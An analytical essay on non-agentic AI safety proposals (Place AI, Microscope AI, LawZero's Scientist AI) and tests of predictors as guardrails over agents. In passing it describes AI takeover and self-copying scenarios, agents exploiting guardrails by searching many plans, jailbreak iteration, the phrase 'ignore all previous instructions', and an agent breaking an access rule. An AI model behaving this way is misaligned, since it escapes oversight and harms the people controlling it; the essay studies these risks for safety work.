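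A more modest version could start from an existing language model. The words and concepts in the model would become objects in a landscape, with related objects close together. A player standing next to a monkey would see a pair of chewing lips nearby, then a banana, with an apple farther off and an old tyre on the horizon. The player would write a sentence by walking from one object to the next, choosing each word from those the model rates as likely. melonusk imagines a writing program that displays hundreds or thousands of possible next words in this way. An ordinary chatbot picks the words itself, according to their probabilities.

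### The change button and the counting of freedoms

In case people build agents anyway, ank wants every citizen to have a change button. If more than half of voters pressed it, the agent would stop and wait for people to reprogram or replace it. The agent should love being changed, which makes the button a democratic form of corrigibility. But ank warns against training an agent just to want to be off, because it might kill everyone who could turn it back on. Countries would also switch their AI off for a day each year to make sure they could still manage without it. In ank's view, Place AI itself would not need the button for safety, since only people could change it.

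ank bases the ethics behind the button on counting freedoms, meaning the futures that someone can bring about. In a good future, humans' freedoms grow faster than AIs' freedoms, and the number of worlds open to people grows faster than the number that rules close off. ank defines a dystopia as a world where people have fewer freedoms than AI agents, and guesses that humanity is already about 10% of the way there. Nobody has done the count, and ank lists it as a project for others.

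Even if someone did the count, it would be hard to interpret. A person with 20 independent yes-or-no choices has 2²⁰ possible futures, or 1,048,576. If a government took away one of those choices, whether to vote for or against it, the number would halve. If it then let the person choose between a red front door and a blue one, the number would return to 1,048,576. A useful measure would have to give some choices more weight than others, and people disagree about the weights. Adding up everyone's freedoms also hides how unequally people share them, although ank wants them to become more equal.

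ank's own model suggests another problem. It is a branching diagram in which time runs downward and each living dot can do nothing, grow left, grow right, or grow in both directions. When two dots try to occupy the same place, that place becomes dead matter. In the example that ank describes, human agents on both sides nearly close off an AI agent in the middle. The AI gets one branch too many and eventually takes everything. If a single freedom can decide the outcome, the totals could look healthy until it was too late.

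### What the safety proof would have to cover

ank calls static places "math-proven safe". The argument is that a frozen shape has no goals and can't change anything, so it can't take over. melonusk supports this with two comparisons. Video games don't leave the console and change the world, and a language model is only a shape in a file until someone runs it.

If a store really performs no actions, it won't copy itself, resist shutdown or acquire resources, because these are all actions. The system itself therefore can't take over, as long as nothing else is running alongside it.

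But being static guarantees little safety, as the comparison with a model file shows. The weights of the most dangerous agent anyone could train would also be numbers on a disk, harmless only until someone ran them. A store of all possible worlds would contain files like this, as well as designs for weapons and instructions for making them. Although the store has no goals, visitors could use its contents for their own, and ank invites them to take out whatever they like.

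The operators could keep dangerous worlds out as a precaution, but ank opposes permanent bans on worlds and asks why anyone would prohibit a complicated geometric shape. One reason is that a shape can be the blueprint of a weapon. To remove such blueprints, someone would have to inspect every world before the public saw it, and that person would have both the dangerous knowledge and the power to decide what everyone else could learn.

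melonusk also argues that a world built for human eyes would be useless to AI agents, because it contains no next words for them to predict. This might have been a reasonable defence against the text-only models of a few years ago. Today's agents can read a screen and navigate websites designed for people. An agent that can do that could probably explore a three-dimensional map too, and it could explore many parts of the map at once.

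The mathematics is less developed than the word "proven" suggests. melonusk proposes a law modelled on E = mc², in which agency equals intelligence times a constant, but also describes the Big Bang as having enormous agency and no intelligence. Under the law, something with no intelligence would have no agency. The same article links to a draft paper on the ethics and asks readers for help with the maths. A 2026 preprint under the name M. G. Usk is meant to formalise these ideas for aligning agents and superintelligence, and to explain how startups could apply them. It might well be possible to prove with a formal model that a store never changes itself, but proving that people are safe from what it holds would also require modelling the store's readers and everything they could build.

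### Too many worlds to store

ank suggests picturing the full system as a world made of very small blocks, like the game Minecraft. Even a tiny world of this kind has too many versions to store. A cube of 10 by 10 by 10 cells has 1,000 cells. If each cell is either full or empty, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 10³⁰¹. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so if every atom could hold one arrangement, each would still have to be shared among about 10²²¹ of them. And these are single moments. A history of just ten moments has about 10³⁰¹⁰ versions.

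A programmer could avoid storing the arrangements by writing a few lines of code that list them all in order. But to get a particular arrangement, a reader has to give its position in the list, and that number is 1,000 bits long, the same length as a cell-by-cell description of the arrangement. The list therefore doesn't help a reader who doesn't already know which arrangement to ask for.

So something has to choose which worlds to build and which to show. ank says visitors could filter the worlds or ask for a random good one. Suppose one world in 10³⁰ contains a working design for a new vaccine. Someone who inspected a billion random worlds every second would need about 30 trillion years to find it. A filter that found it in an afternoon would need extensive knowledge of biology and a very clever search method, which are most of what people want a superintelligence for. The intelligence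 would then be in the filter, which, unlike the stored worlds, is not static. Yudkowsky thought any useful tool would still contain this kind of powerful search.

ank partly anticipates this. One passage in *Effective Utopia & Startup Ways There* describes an active AI that makes itself simpler and gradually "freezes" until it becomes the place, while people replace its processors with hard drives. That might make the finished system safer, but the riskiest period would come earlier, while the AI was still active and deciding what to put in the store. A builder with bad goals could leave behind a world that misled its visitors for as long as they used it.

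Complete static stores of answers exist for small problems. Chess programmers have calculated the correct result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, more than 400 trillion positions. Anyone can look up the best move in these tables, which are more accurate than any grandmaster. The tables have no goals, and a simple, exhaustive procedure produced them, so nobody has to trust an intelligent builder. They are the best evidence that stored knowledge can be both superhuman and harmless. But a table for the full game would be much harder to produce, because each additional piece multiplies the number of positions and a game starts with 32 pieces.

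As ank accepts, an exact simulation of the world would run no faster than the world itself, so one that started from the Big Bang would need about 14 billion years to reach the present. Simpler simulations are faster, but ank agrees that nobody could be completely sure of their predictions. This is hard to reconcile with ank's promise in the same text that visitors will see all the consequences of their choices before they make them.

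ank uses the same limit as an argument against agents. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligent agent would make mistakes, because it couldn't see the long-term effects of what it did. People make mistakes too, but there are billions of them and each person's errors are usually slow and small. One superintelligent agent could make an enormous error in an instant. This is a good argument for preferring advice to action, since a wrong forecast does no harm until somebody relies on it. It gets weaker if everyone consults the same place. Billions of people who trusted the same flawed simulation could all make the same mistake at once.

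### Reading a network instead of running it

Microscope AI is a more technical proposal related to the idea of entering a model to see what it has learned. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a summary of the thinking of Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Developers would train a network to predict some part of the world, such as how proteins behave, then study what it had learned without using its outputs to make decisions. People would act on that knowledge themselves.

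Microscope AI avoids the storage problem because training has already compressed the data into a network of manageable size. It also offers some protection against answers designed to please, since researchers examine how the network represents a protein instead of asking it questions. But the network has to run during training, and if a goal-seeking process developed inside it, what researchers found there might not be trustworthy. In a later survey of safety proposals, Hubinger therefore included a check that the network was not running its own search. He also noted that microscope AI cannot replace an agent when people want the AI itself to do the work.

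Olah's hopes for Microscope AI depend on how readable networks will be as they improve. He expected very simple models to be easy to understand and somewhat stronger ones to be confusing, because they have only half-learned the relevant concepts. Models near human level might become clearer again, as their concepts came to resemble human ones. Beyond that, he thought, a network might rely on concepts too alien for people to follow, in which case the method would work worst for superintelligence, where people would need it most.

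### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess allows a direct test of whether people can learn from a network that plays better than they do. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

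They first looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from the inferior lines it had considered. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and kept it only if a weaker version of the network played better in relevant positions after training on examples of it, which suggested the concept was teachable. They also checked that the concept was characteristic of AlphaZero's games and not of human ones. Most candidates failed these tests.

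For each remaining concept, the researchers made puzzles from positions that illustrated it. The grandmasters first solved some of the puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the last set than on the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

In this small study, each grandmaster saw only about a dozen puzzles in each phase, so the smallest gain amounts to about one more correct answer. There was no control group that solved the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with an unusual type of puzzle. Still, it is striking that a few examples seem to have taught some of the best players in the world anything new about chess.

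This is encouraging for the last step of a static design, in which people learn from the machine and then make their own decisions, but it is weaker evidence about the earlier steps. AlphaZero acquired its knowledge by acting, over millions of games, and the researchers used its search to find the concepts and show the correct lines. Chess positions are also easy to analyse further, so the grandmasters could check what they were taught. Someone who learned an unfamiliar concept about economics or war from a superintelligence would have no such way to check it. And the grandmasters learned only a few ideas from AlphaZero, far short of learning to play like it.

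### Findings in biology

Biologists have begun to use the same approach on models that predict properties of proteins and DNA. In *InterPLM* (2024), Elana Simon and James Zou studied ESM-2, a model trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Its neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. Simon and Zou trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules, compared with at most 46 neurons per layer. Some features also pointed to labels missing from a protein database.

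The companies Goodfire and Prima Mente examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in the blood, and reported in January 2026 that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. They described this as a new class of marker for the disease. Once researchers know about such a signal, they can measure it and test it on other patients without using the model, which makes it much safer to act on than a finding they have to take on trust.

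These results come from narrow models, and Simon and Zou could identify features most easily where biologists already had a name for them. A feature that matches no known concept could be a discovery or just noise. Simon and Zou asked a language model to suggest descriptions for many of these unmatched features. That is a sensible way to deal with thousands of features, but if people need an AI guide to make sense of a superintelligent network, they are again relying on an AI they have to trust.

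### Thirty days in a simulated company

The managers who want to leave a research agent unattended for thirty days could use a place AI to visit simulated versions of the run. They might see the agent copy itself to an outside computer on day eleven in one version and behave well in another. Walking through the failure could persuade them more than a probability on a screen would, and engineers could look for the moment it began.

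However, building these worlds requires simulating the agent. An exact simulation would take at least thirty days by ank's reasoning, so the real run could finish before the company learned the result of one version. Simulating a hundred versions would take more than eight years one after another, or would require a hundred sealed computer systems running at the same time. Each system would also contain a working copy of the dangerous agent. ank proposes testing powerful models inside nested layers of containment, which would be necessary here, but the safety of the test would then depend on the containment. A simplified simulation would be quicker and safer, but it could miss the behaviour the managers were looking for.

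A microscope might be more practical. Engineers could use it to examine the agent's network for signs that it was planning to copy itself, and cancel the run if they found any. They would still have to recognise such a plan, and finding nothing would not prove there was none.

In either case, the place AI only gives the managers information. It can't cancel the run, search for a copy that has already left, or influence a rival company whose managers never visit it. ank regards criminals and hostile states as the most likely sources of a dangerous agent, and they have little reason to consult a place AI before starting one.

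ank also expects place AI to arrive slightly later than superintelligent agents, because it needs better virtual reality or brain-computer interfaces and a digital copy of Earth. Agents would probably still work faster than all the people exploring simulated worlds. For these reasons ank combines the design with an international ban on agents above a certain level of autonomy, and melonusk wants the ban to last until someone proves that agents are safe. Governments would have to enforce the ban, and they would have to do it before the place existed.

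## Scientist AI: a predictor trained with no stake in outcomes, 2025 to 2026

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, is developing Scientist AI, a proposed predictor with no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, founded LawZero and leads its research. Unlike Place AI, which would leave people to search a store of worlds, Scientist AI would compute an answer to each question. Its designers have published a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to make it dangerous.

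The design Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2025 combined a world model, which would generate theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which would use those theories to answer questions. They expected people to use it to speed up science, check the actions of AI agents, and study whether anyone can safely build a superintelligent agent. They wanted that study partly because people might need such an agent to defend themselves against a rogue one. So even leading advocates of an AI that doesn't act thought it might not be enough to prevent a takeover.

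The design has changed since then. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described a design in which a generator proposes hypotheses and arguments and an estimator assigns them probabilities. This design allowed the generator to be misleading or even self-serving, as long as the estimator stayed neutral. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio and colleagues published in July, the estimator became the Predictor and the generator the Explainer.

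### "Someone said X" and "X"

Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people wrote for their own purposes, such as to persuade or deceive. LawZero would rewrite the text before training so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* calls this step contextualization and sorts every record into two kinds. Factual statements report direct measurements, program outputs or proven theorems. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular person said something at a particular time and place.

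A web page claiming that the Earth is flat would enter the data as the fact that its author made the claim. From a million such pages, the predictor would learn a lot about the people who write them, but it wouldn't have to become any more likely to report that the Earth is flat. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true statement when it is recorded as something a particular person said.

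In history, politics and psychology, nearly all the data would be communication acts, and a predictor trained on them might learn only what people tend to say. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that whenever the predictor explains why someone claimed X, the possible explanations include X being true. Training then pushes the predictor to give X a probability, even though the data never label X as true or false. A user can later ask about X in the factual form and get the estimated probability that X is true, instead of a guess at what a person would say about it.

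This depends on facts usually being a good explanation of what people say, which seems reasonable for weather reports but less so for subjects where most writers repeat the same mistake. It also depends on the factual form keeping its meaning in subjects where the training data rarely use it. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing this by asking pairs of questions that differ only in form, and by checking whether paraphrasing or translating a question changes the answer.

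They list what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a finished method. Someone will have to decide which scientific results count as measurements and which are only claims, and a mistake would be hard to correct because the predictor would treat the result as true.

### The probability it aims for

Training pushes the predictor toward the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of starting beliefs (the prior) and the data. Each theory of the world has a weight equal to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1. The prior favours short theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

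Suppose two theories describe how a chemical behaves. The longer one takes three more bits to write down, so its prior probability is an eighth of the shorter one's, but it makes the observed data eight times as likely. The two theories are therefore equally probable given the data. If a new mixture has no chance of exploding under the short theory and a 20% chance under the long one, the posterior probability of an explosion is 10%. A model trained in the ordinary way could learn only the short theory and predict no danger, because both theories fit the data well enough.

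Bengio and colleagues used the same prior to argue that the AI would be unlikely to have a hidden agenda. A theory that contained instructions for an agent would take more bits to describe, and computing power spent on the agent's plans could not be used to make accurate predictions.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for questions about the whole world. The training objective reaches its minimum only when the predictor matches the posterior on every question, so more computing power should bring the predictor closer to it. But the posterior can be wrong too, if the data are poor or the prior is bad. When Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest, they mean that its answers depend on the prior, the data and the kinds of theory it can represent, and never on the effects the answers would have.

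The predictor can answer immediately or with help from the Explainer, which proposes statements that bear on the question. Take the company that plans to leave an agent unattended for thirty days, and suppose someone asks whether the agent will copy itself to an outside computer. The Explainer might propose the statement "the agent has found a password for an outside server". If the predictor gives that statement a probability of 20%, and gives copying a probability of 50% if it is true and 1% if it is false, the answer is

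0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108,

or about 11%. In practice the system would average over several sets of statements. The engineers also learn something they can check, because they can look for the password. The Explainer only chooses which statements to consider, and the predictor assigns all the probabilities, so a misleading suggestion should do limited harm. An important possibility that the Explainer never proposes is harder to guard against.

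### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training never rewards a model for the effects of its answers, so a predictor would get no reward for setting off a bank run with its forecast. The objective, the updates and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on the real, predicted or desired effects of releasing the answers. Developers therefore can't train the predictor on users' ratings, or release ten versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often.

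The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Each possible answer to "what would happen if this forecast were public?" has a posterior probability, as with any other question, and training scores the predictor on how closely it matches that probability. It doesn't score better when the effects are nicer or easier to predict. If developers later observe the effects of a released forecast, they may add those observations to the data for a new training run.

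Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally, using symmetry. They consider swaps that leave the past unchanged and only exchange possible futures with the same prior probability. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same after any such swap, once the questions have been changed to match. The posterior has this property, and they require the training process to treat swapped futures alike too.

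They illustrate the definition with a marker that starts at 0 on a line and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, a predictor publishes the probability that the marker will move right. If the published number is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to publish. The predictor could bring the marker to +10 by publishing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

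Swapping left and right in this world leaves the prior unchanged, so an invariant predictor must behave in mirror-image ways at mirror-image positions. If it publishes 75% at +5, it must publish 25% at −5. At 0, it must publish 50%.

| Where the forecasts push the marker | Forecast at −5 | Forecast at 0 | Forecast at +5 | Consequence-invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To +10 from everywhere | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
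| To 0 from everywhere | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| To +10 from the right half, to −10 from the left half | 25% | 50% | 75% | Yes |

The definition therefore rules out steering the marker to +10 from every starting point, but it allows steering to 0, because that rule stays the same when mirrored. It also allows a predictor to push the marker away from 0, as long as it pushes equally hard on both sides. In a second version of the example, the marker moves around a circle from a random starting point. No position on the circle is special, so an invariant predictor can't steer toward any particular one.

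How much this protects people in practice depends on how many equally likely mirror images a harmful outcome has, and on whether the system's language can describe them. Bengio and colleagues leave that analysis for later. An AI takeover has no obvious mirror image. The formal property is also difficult to test from outside, and a half-trained predictor may violate it because its errors are lopsided. The informal rule, that nobody rewards the predictor for what its answers cause, probably protects people more.

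### The guardrail rule

The predictor always produces a number, and a scaffold decides what to do with it. Every choice that depends on consequences belongs in the scaffold's code, where auditors can read the criteria. For example, if several forecasts would each come true once published, the scaffold may choose the one with the lowest predicted chance of harm.

Before the system goes into use, its designers name a harmful event H. For each answer, the scaffold then gets two estimates from the predictor: the chance of H if it releases the answer, and the chance of H if it releases nothing. It compares them in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and it withholds the answer if

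log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose releasing an answer raises the estimated chance of harm from 0.001 to 0.004. The odds become about four times as high, so the log-odds rise by about 1.39, and a threshold of 1 withholds the answer. With that threshold, an answer can raise a risk of 0.001 to just under 0.0027.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would make at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives it a 55% chance of working. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to a harmful outcome on the designers' list, so the user gets a symbol meaning "no prediction" instead.

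Because the rule uses log-odds, it is stricter about rare harms than likely ones. An answer that raised the chance of harm from 30% to 50% would increase the log-odds by only 0.85, which is below the same threshold of 1, so the rule would allow it. That answer adds 20 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.3 for the answer that the rule blocks. Designers who care about total harm would probably want to limit the increase in percentage points as well.

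Small increases can also add up. If 50 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.1 and the effects accumulated, a risk of 0.1% would grow to about 13%, even though each answer was far below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, on the added risk from everything the system releases. They suggest dividing this limit among the answers, but someone would first have to show how the risks of separate answers combine in a particular use.

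### When silence is dangerous

The rule assumes that releasing nothing is the safe option. That assumption is usually sensible when a stranger asks about toxins, but it may be wrong when a takeover is already under way.

Suppose the unattended agent has copied itself to computers in several countries, and the people trying to stop it ask how to break into those computers and disable the copies. Criminals could use the same method. If the designers defined H as a major cyberattack, and the answer raised its chance from 0.001 to 0.004, the scaffold would refuse, even if the method would cut the chance of a takeover from 50% to 20%. If they had defined H to include a takeover as well, the answer would lower the total risk and the scaffold would release it. The scaffold could therefore withhold help that people need because its designers didn't foresee this emergency when they defined H.

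Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. When the guardrail controls an agent, someone must also specify a cautious fallback, because stopping the agent mid-task may be more dangerous than letting it finish.

Their definition of a dangerous predictor rests on the same assumption. They measure how much more harm a guarded predictor causes than one that never answers, so a predictor that stayed silent throughout a takeover would count as safe. A low probability of getting a dangerous predictor is therefore reassuring about the predictor itself, but it doesn't show how likely people are to stay in control.

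### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

A predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would have no agenda, but real training stops short of perfection. The worry is that training might produce a dangerous predictor along the way, one that gives false reassurance exactly where reassurance lets a harmful plan succeed. The main theorem of the July paper limits the probability of this at every step of training:

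probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both terms depend on grouping all possible predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

With illustrative numbers, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band and training can make dangerous ones up to 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the limit would rise to 1 and give no assurance of safety.

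Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine the predictor as a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that gradually damages 100 healthy users. If each user's conversations had 100 critical moments, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

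Bengio and colleagues present this only as a rough sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. If a predictor has wrongly learned that a certain kind of persuasion is harmless, that one mistake could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100 had learned it, R_shell would be at least 1%, and even a C_bad of 100 would make the theorem useless. They warn in a technical appendix that the rarity argument can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that the training objective barely constrains.

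They argue that C_bad is small because training contains no signal about harm in the world. Training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident, if something visible to the training process happened to correlate with danger. Researchers could look for such accidents by taking predictors with similar scores and checking whether their gradients, for example, distinguish those in a stand-in dangerous group.

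Nobody can calculate either number directly for a real system. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't generate many of them and count the dangerous ones among the good predictors. They can search for dangerous predictors in a narrow band. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

### What carries the argument

Given that C_bad is limited, the proof takes only a few lines. Nearly all the difficulty is in the assumptions that make the limit small and useful.

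| Assumption | Why it matters | Status in the July 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't make dangerous predictors much more common | The theorem requires it | Informal argument, no measurements |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | Otherwise the limit is too high to help | Informal argument, no proof for any specific harm |
| Training is consequence-invariant | It is the main reason to expect a small C_bad | A design requirement that is hard to verify from outside |
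| The prior and the data are neutral | Someone could otherwise build a harmful bias into the target | Assumed |
| A perfect predictor's guarded answers stay within the risk limit | Otherwise even perfect training could end in harm | Needs checking for each use |
| Factual questions keep their intended meaning | The guardrail has to interpret H correctly | Proposed tests, no results |

Readers who doubt the first two assumptions can still rely on a weaker result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded answers become about as safe as the posterior's. Bengio and colleagues wanted the stronger theorem because this result doesn't cover predictors that people use before training brings them close to the posterior.

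In both results, what counts as dangerous depends on the posterior rather than the true state of the world. If the training data contained nothing about some new kind of weapon, the guardrail might fail to detect the danger, and the definition of a dangerous predictor would not cover it either.

The theorem covers only hidden goals in the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse by people, errors caused by too little data or computing power, agents that developers build on the predictor, and interactions between predictors. Two predictors that are safe separately might still influence each other's forecasts, for example if each one's published answers affected the events the other was predicting.

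The theorem also doesn't cover hostile questions or poisoned data, though contextualization may help with both. An instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" would reach the predictor as a record that somebody wrote those words, and the predictor has not been trained to follow instructions.

To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting the public ask only factual questions, not questions about how agents would behave. Otherwise someone could ask what an expert chemist in their position would do to make a drug, then follow the answer. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio said he now thinks a small group using AI to build a dictatorship is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent the latter.

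### Is a predictor really so different from an agent?

Some critics think the distinction between predictors and agents is drawn too sharply. A program that only rates chess moves seems to be a predictor, but if someone always plays its highest-rated move, it becomes a chess player without any change to the program itself. On this view, knowing that a system is a predictor is little help in judging how dangerous it would be once people start following its advice.

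Defenders of the design reply that agency is a matter of degree and that training largely determines the degree. At one extreme, developers could train a system for years on a company's share price, with thousands of actions a day. Any system that did well would have to be good at changing the world. A predictor scored only on how well its answers fit a fixed dataset is near the other extreme. Its answers shouldn't depend on how people will use them, whereas an agent adjusts its output to bring about a particular result. This argument seems right, but it only gives a reason to expect less agency from such training and doesn't prove there will be none. If such training also needs much more computing power to reach the same ability, some of the advantage could disappear.

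A more specific objection is that the 2026 predictor needs some model of itself and its readers, because it has to forecast the effects of its own published answers. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that Scientist AI would have no awareness of its own situation, and suggested leaving the AI out of questions or asking about an imaginary world that its answers couldn't affect. The 2026 predictor would still keep no memory between questions, but the case for its safety now depends less on its ignorance of itself and more on the absence of any reward for using what it knows.

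*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises an earlier proof by Bengio and others about a guardrail that rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much risk. The proof works only if the true theory of the world is among those the system considers. For a system used everywhere, checking this would mean checking that it understands the world well enough to recognise harm, which is most of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The argument for the 2026 predictor's accuracy makes a similar assumption. The new theorem avoids that assumption only because it measures danger against the posterior.

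According to the same critique, no theorem about training can stop someone from adding a scaffold that turns the predictor into an agent. It supports this with two phrases that Fornasiere and colleagues actually wrote about ordinary language models, but the conclusion still holds. Whoever controls access to the predictor is therefore responsible for keeping it from being turned into an agent.

### LawZero's plan to build agents

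LawZero intends to add such a scaffold itself. Bengio told Wiblin that he had overemphasised the non-agentic predictor, even though companies and their customers want agents. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he describes asking the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A scaffold could compare the answers for many actions and carry out the best action.

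Multiplying the probabilities of the two goals can hide a serious risk. Suppose plan A has a 90% chance of doing what the user wants and a 90% chance of being safe, while plan B has chances of 75% and 99.9%. If the chances are independent, plan A has an 81% chance of achieving both goals and plan B about 75%. The scaffold would choose plan A, even though it has a 10% chance of violating the safety goal. A scaffold like this would still need a separate limit on the risk of harm.

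Bengio is more concerned about an agent that learns to exploit its guardrail. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000. An agent that considered a million dangerous plans would find about 100 that pass, and if those plans looked very effective, it would tend to choose them. People who jailbreak chatbots do something similar when they try one wording after another until the safeguards fail.

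He proposes using the same model for both jobs, so that an agent doesn't train against a separate and possibly weaker guardrail. The model would also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and the system would reject actions that the model couldn't assess reliably. That should remove many of the errors an agent could exploit, but not those where the model is confident and wrong, which a search for the highest-scoring action is likely to find.

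Bengio says developers can use the mathematics behind the predictor to give an agent the same kind of guarantee, if they modify the training. The July paper doesn't prove this, and it warns that training the predictor itself on feedback from its actions would bring back the pressure that consequence-invariance removes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes agents as a subject of current research.

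If the plan works, people could have an agent fast enough to pursue escaped copies, and a predictor that gives honest predictions of what the agent is about to do. But the system would no longer be static. Someone would have to choose the agent's goals and decide how much risk it may take, and the argument for the predictor's safety doesn't help with either decision.

### Will it come in time?

Bengio's critics also say that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the leading systems are improving quickly and are expensive to match. By April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors, according to Wiblin. It hoped to raise hundreds of millions with help from governments, but training a system as large as the leading ones would cost billions.

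The gap matters most for guardrails, the use LawZero wants to offer first. A guardrail has to match the agent it guards, so a small predictor would be of limited use against the most advanced agents, which most need guarding.

Bengio replied that developers could keep their existing neural networks, most of their training methods and the same raw text, and change mainly the training objective and the form of the data. He didn't think this would take a decade. He also expected that a model trained to find causes would cope better with unfamiliar situations, and might therefore be more capable than today's models. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably invest in a method that gave them better products. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too busy competing to try a different method.

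He argues more broadly that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so people should try several approaches at once. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't make the work more likely to finish before someone builds a dangerous agent.

The July paper reports no results from a trained Scientist AI. LawZero is pursuing two kinds of experiments. In the first, it trains small models from scratch and compares them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. This would test the actual design, but success in small models might not carry over to large ones. In the second, it retrains existing models whose weights anyone can download to behave more like Scientist AI. This could show fairly soon whether a capable model can become more honest without losing its abilities, but the mathematical guarantees wouldn't apply because such a model has already learned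 to imitate people.

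## Predictors as guards over agents: the tests so far

LawZero wants to use Scientist AI first to guard other companies' agents, and it plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. For now, the evidence about predictors as guards comes from tests of other models in that role. These guards have often made agents safer, but the gains vary widely between tests, and the guards can make agents somewhat less useful.

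### Advice and vetoes

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, illustrate the arrangement with an agent that tries to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Ordinary code compares these estimates with limits that people set in advance. It can then allow the installation, ask the agent for a different plan, refer the decision to a person or block the patch. This code, which controls the agent's tools and network connections, holds the power to stop the agent.

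The same forecast can also serve only as advice. Suppose an agent is about to publish a report that still contains private names. It can ask for the forecast, read that the names should be removed, and publish anyway. A veto based on the forecast would block the report, and each new draft would have to pass the same check.

### Four agents with and without a guard

Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared the two arrangements in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026). They used four language models as agents: OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash and two Chinese models, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. In the main runs, each model also made the predictions about its own actions. The agents worked in two test environments. In HarnessAudit, they did digital office work under rules about which tools and information they could use. In IS-Bench, they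 did simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan.

Each agent worked first without predictions, then with a predictor it could consult, and then with a binding veto. The table shows the results for digital work on scales from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice | Safety, veto | Completion, no prediction | Completion, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 82.41 |
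| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 85.15 |

The veto made all four agents safer, though GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less of their work. Advice made two agents slightly safer and two slightly less safe. Qwen's drop in safety with advice was probably not a fluke, because when Zhao and colleagues had two other models make the predictions for Qwen, advice again lowered its safety score, by about five or six points, and the veto again raised it.

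Agents asked for advice in only 25% to 47% of the digital tasks. They usually changed their next action after getting advice, but their recorded rate of correcting unsafe actions never exceeded 20%. Some treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to do what they had already prepared. One agent filed a compliance report after such a forecast, and the evaluator found it had broken an access rule.

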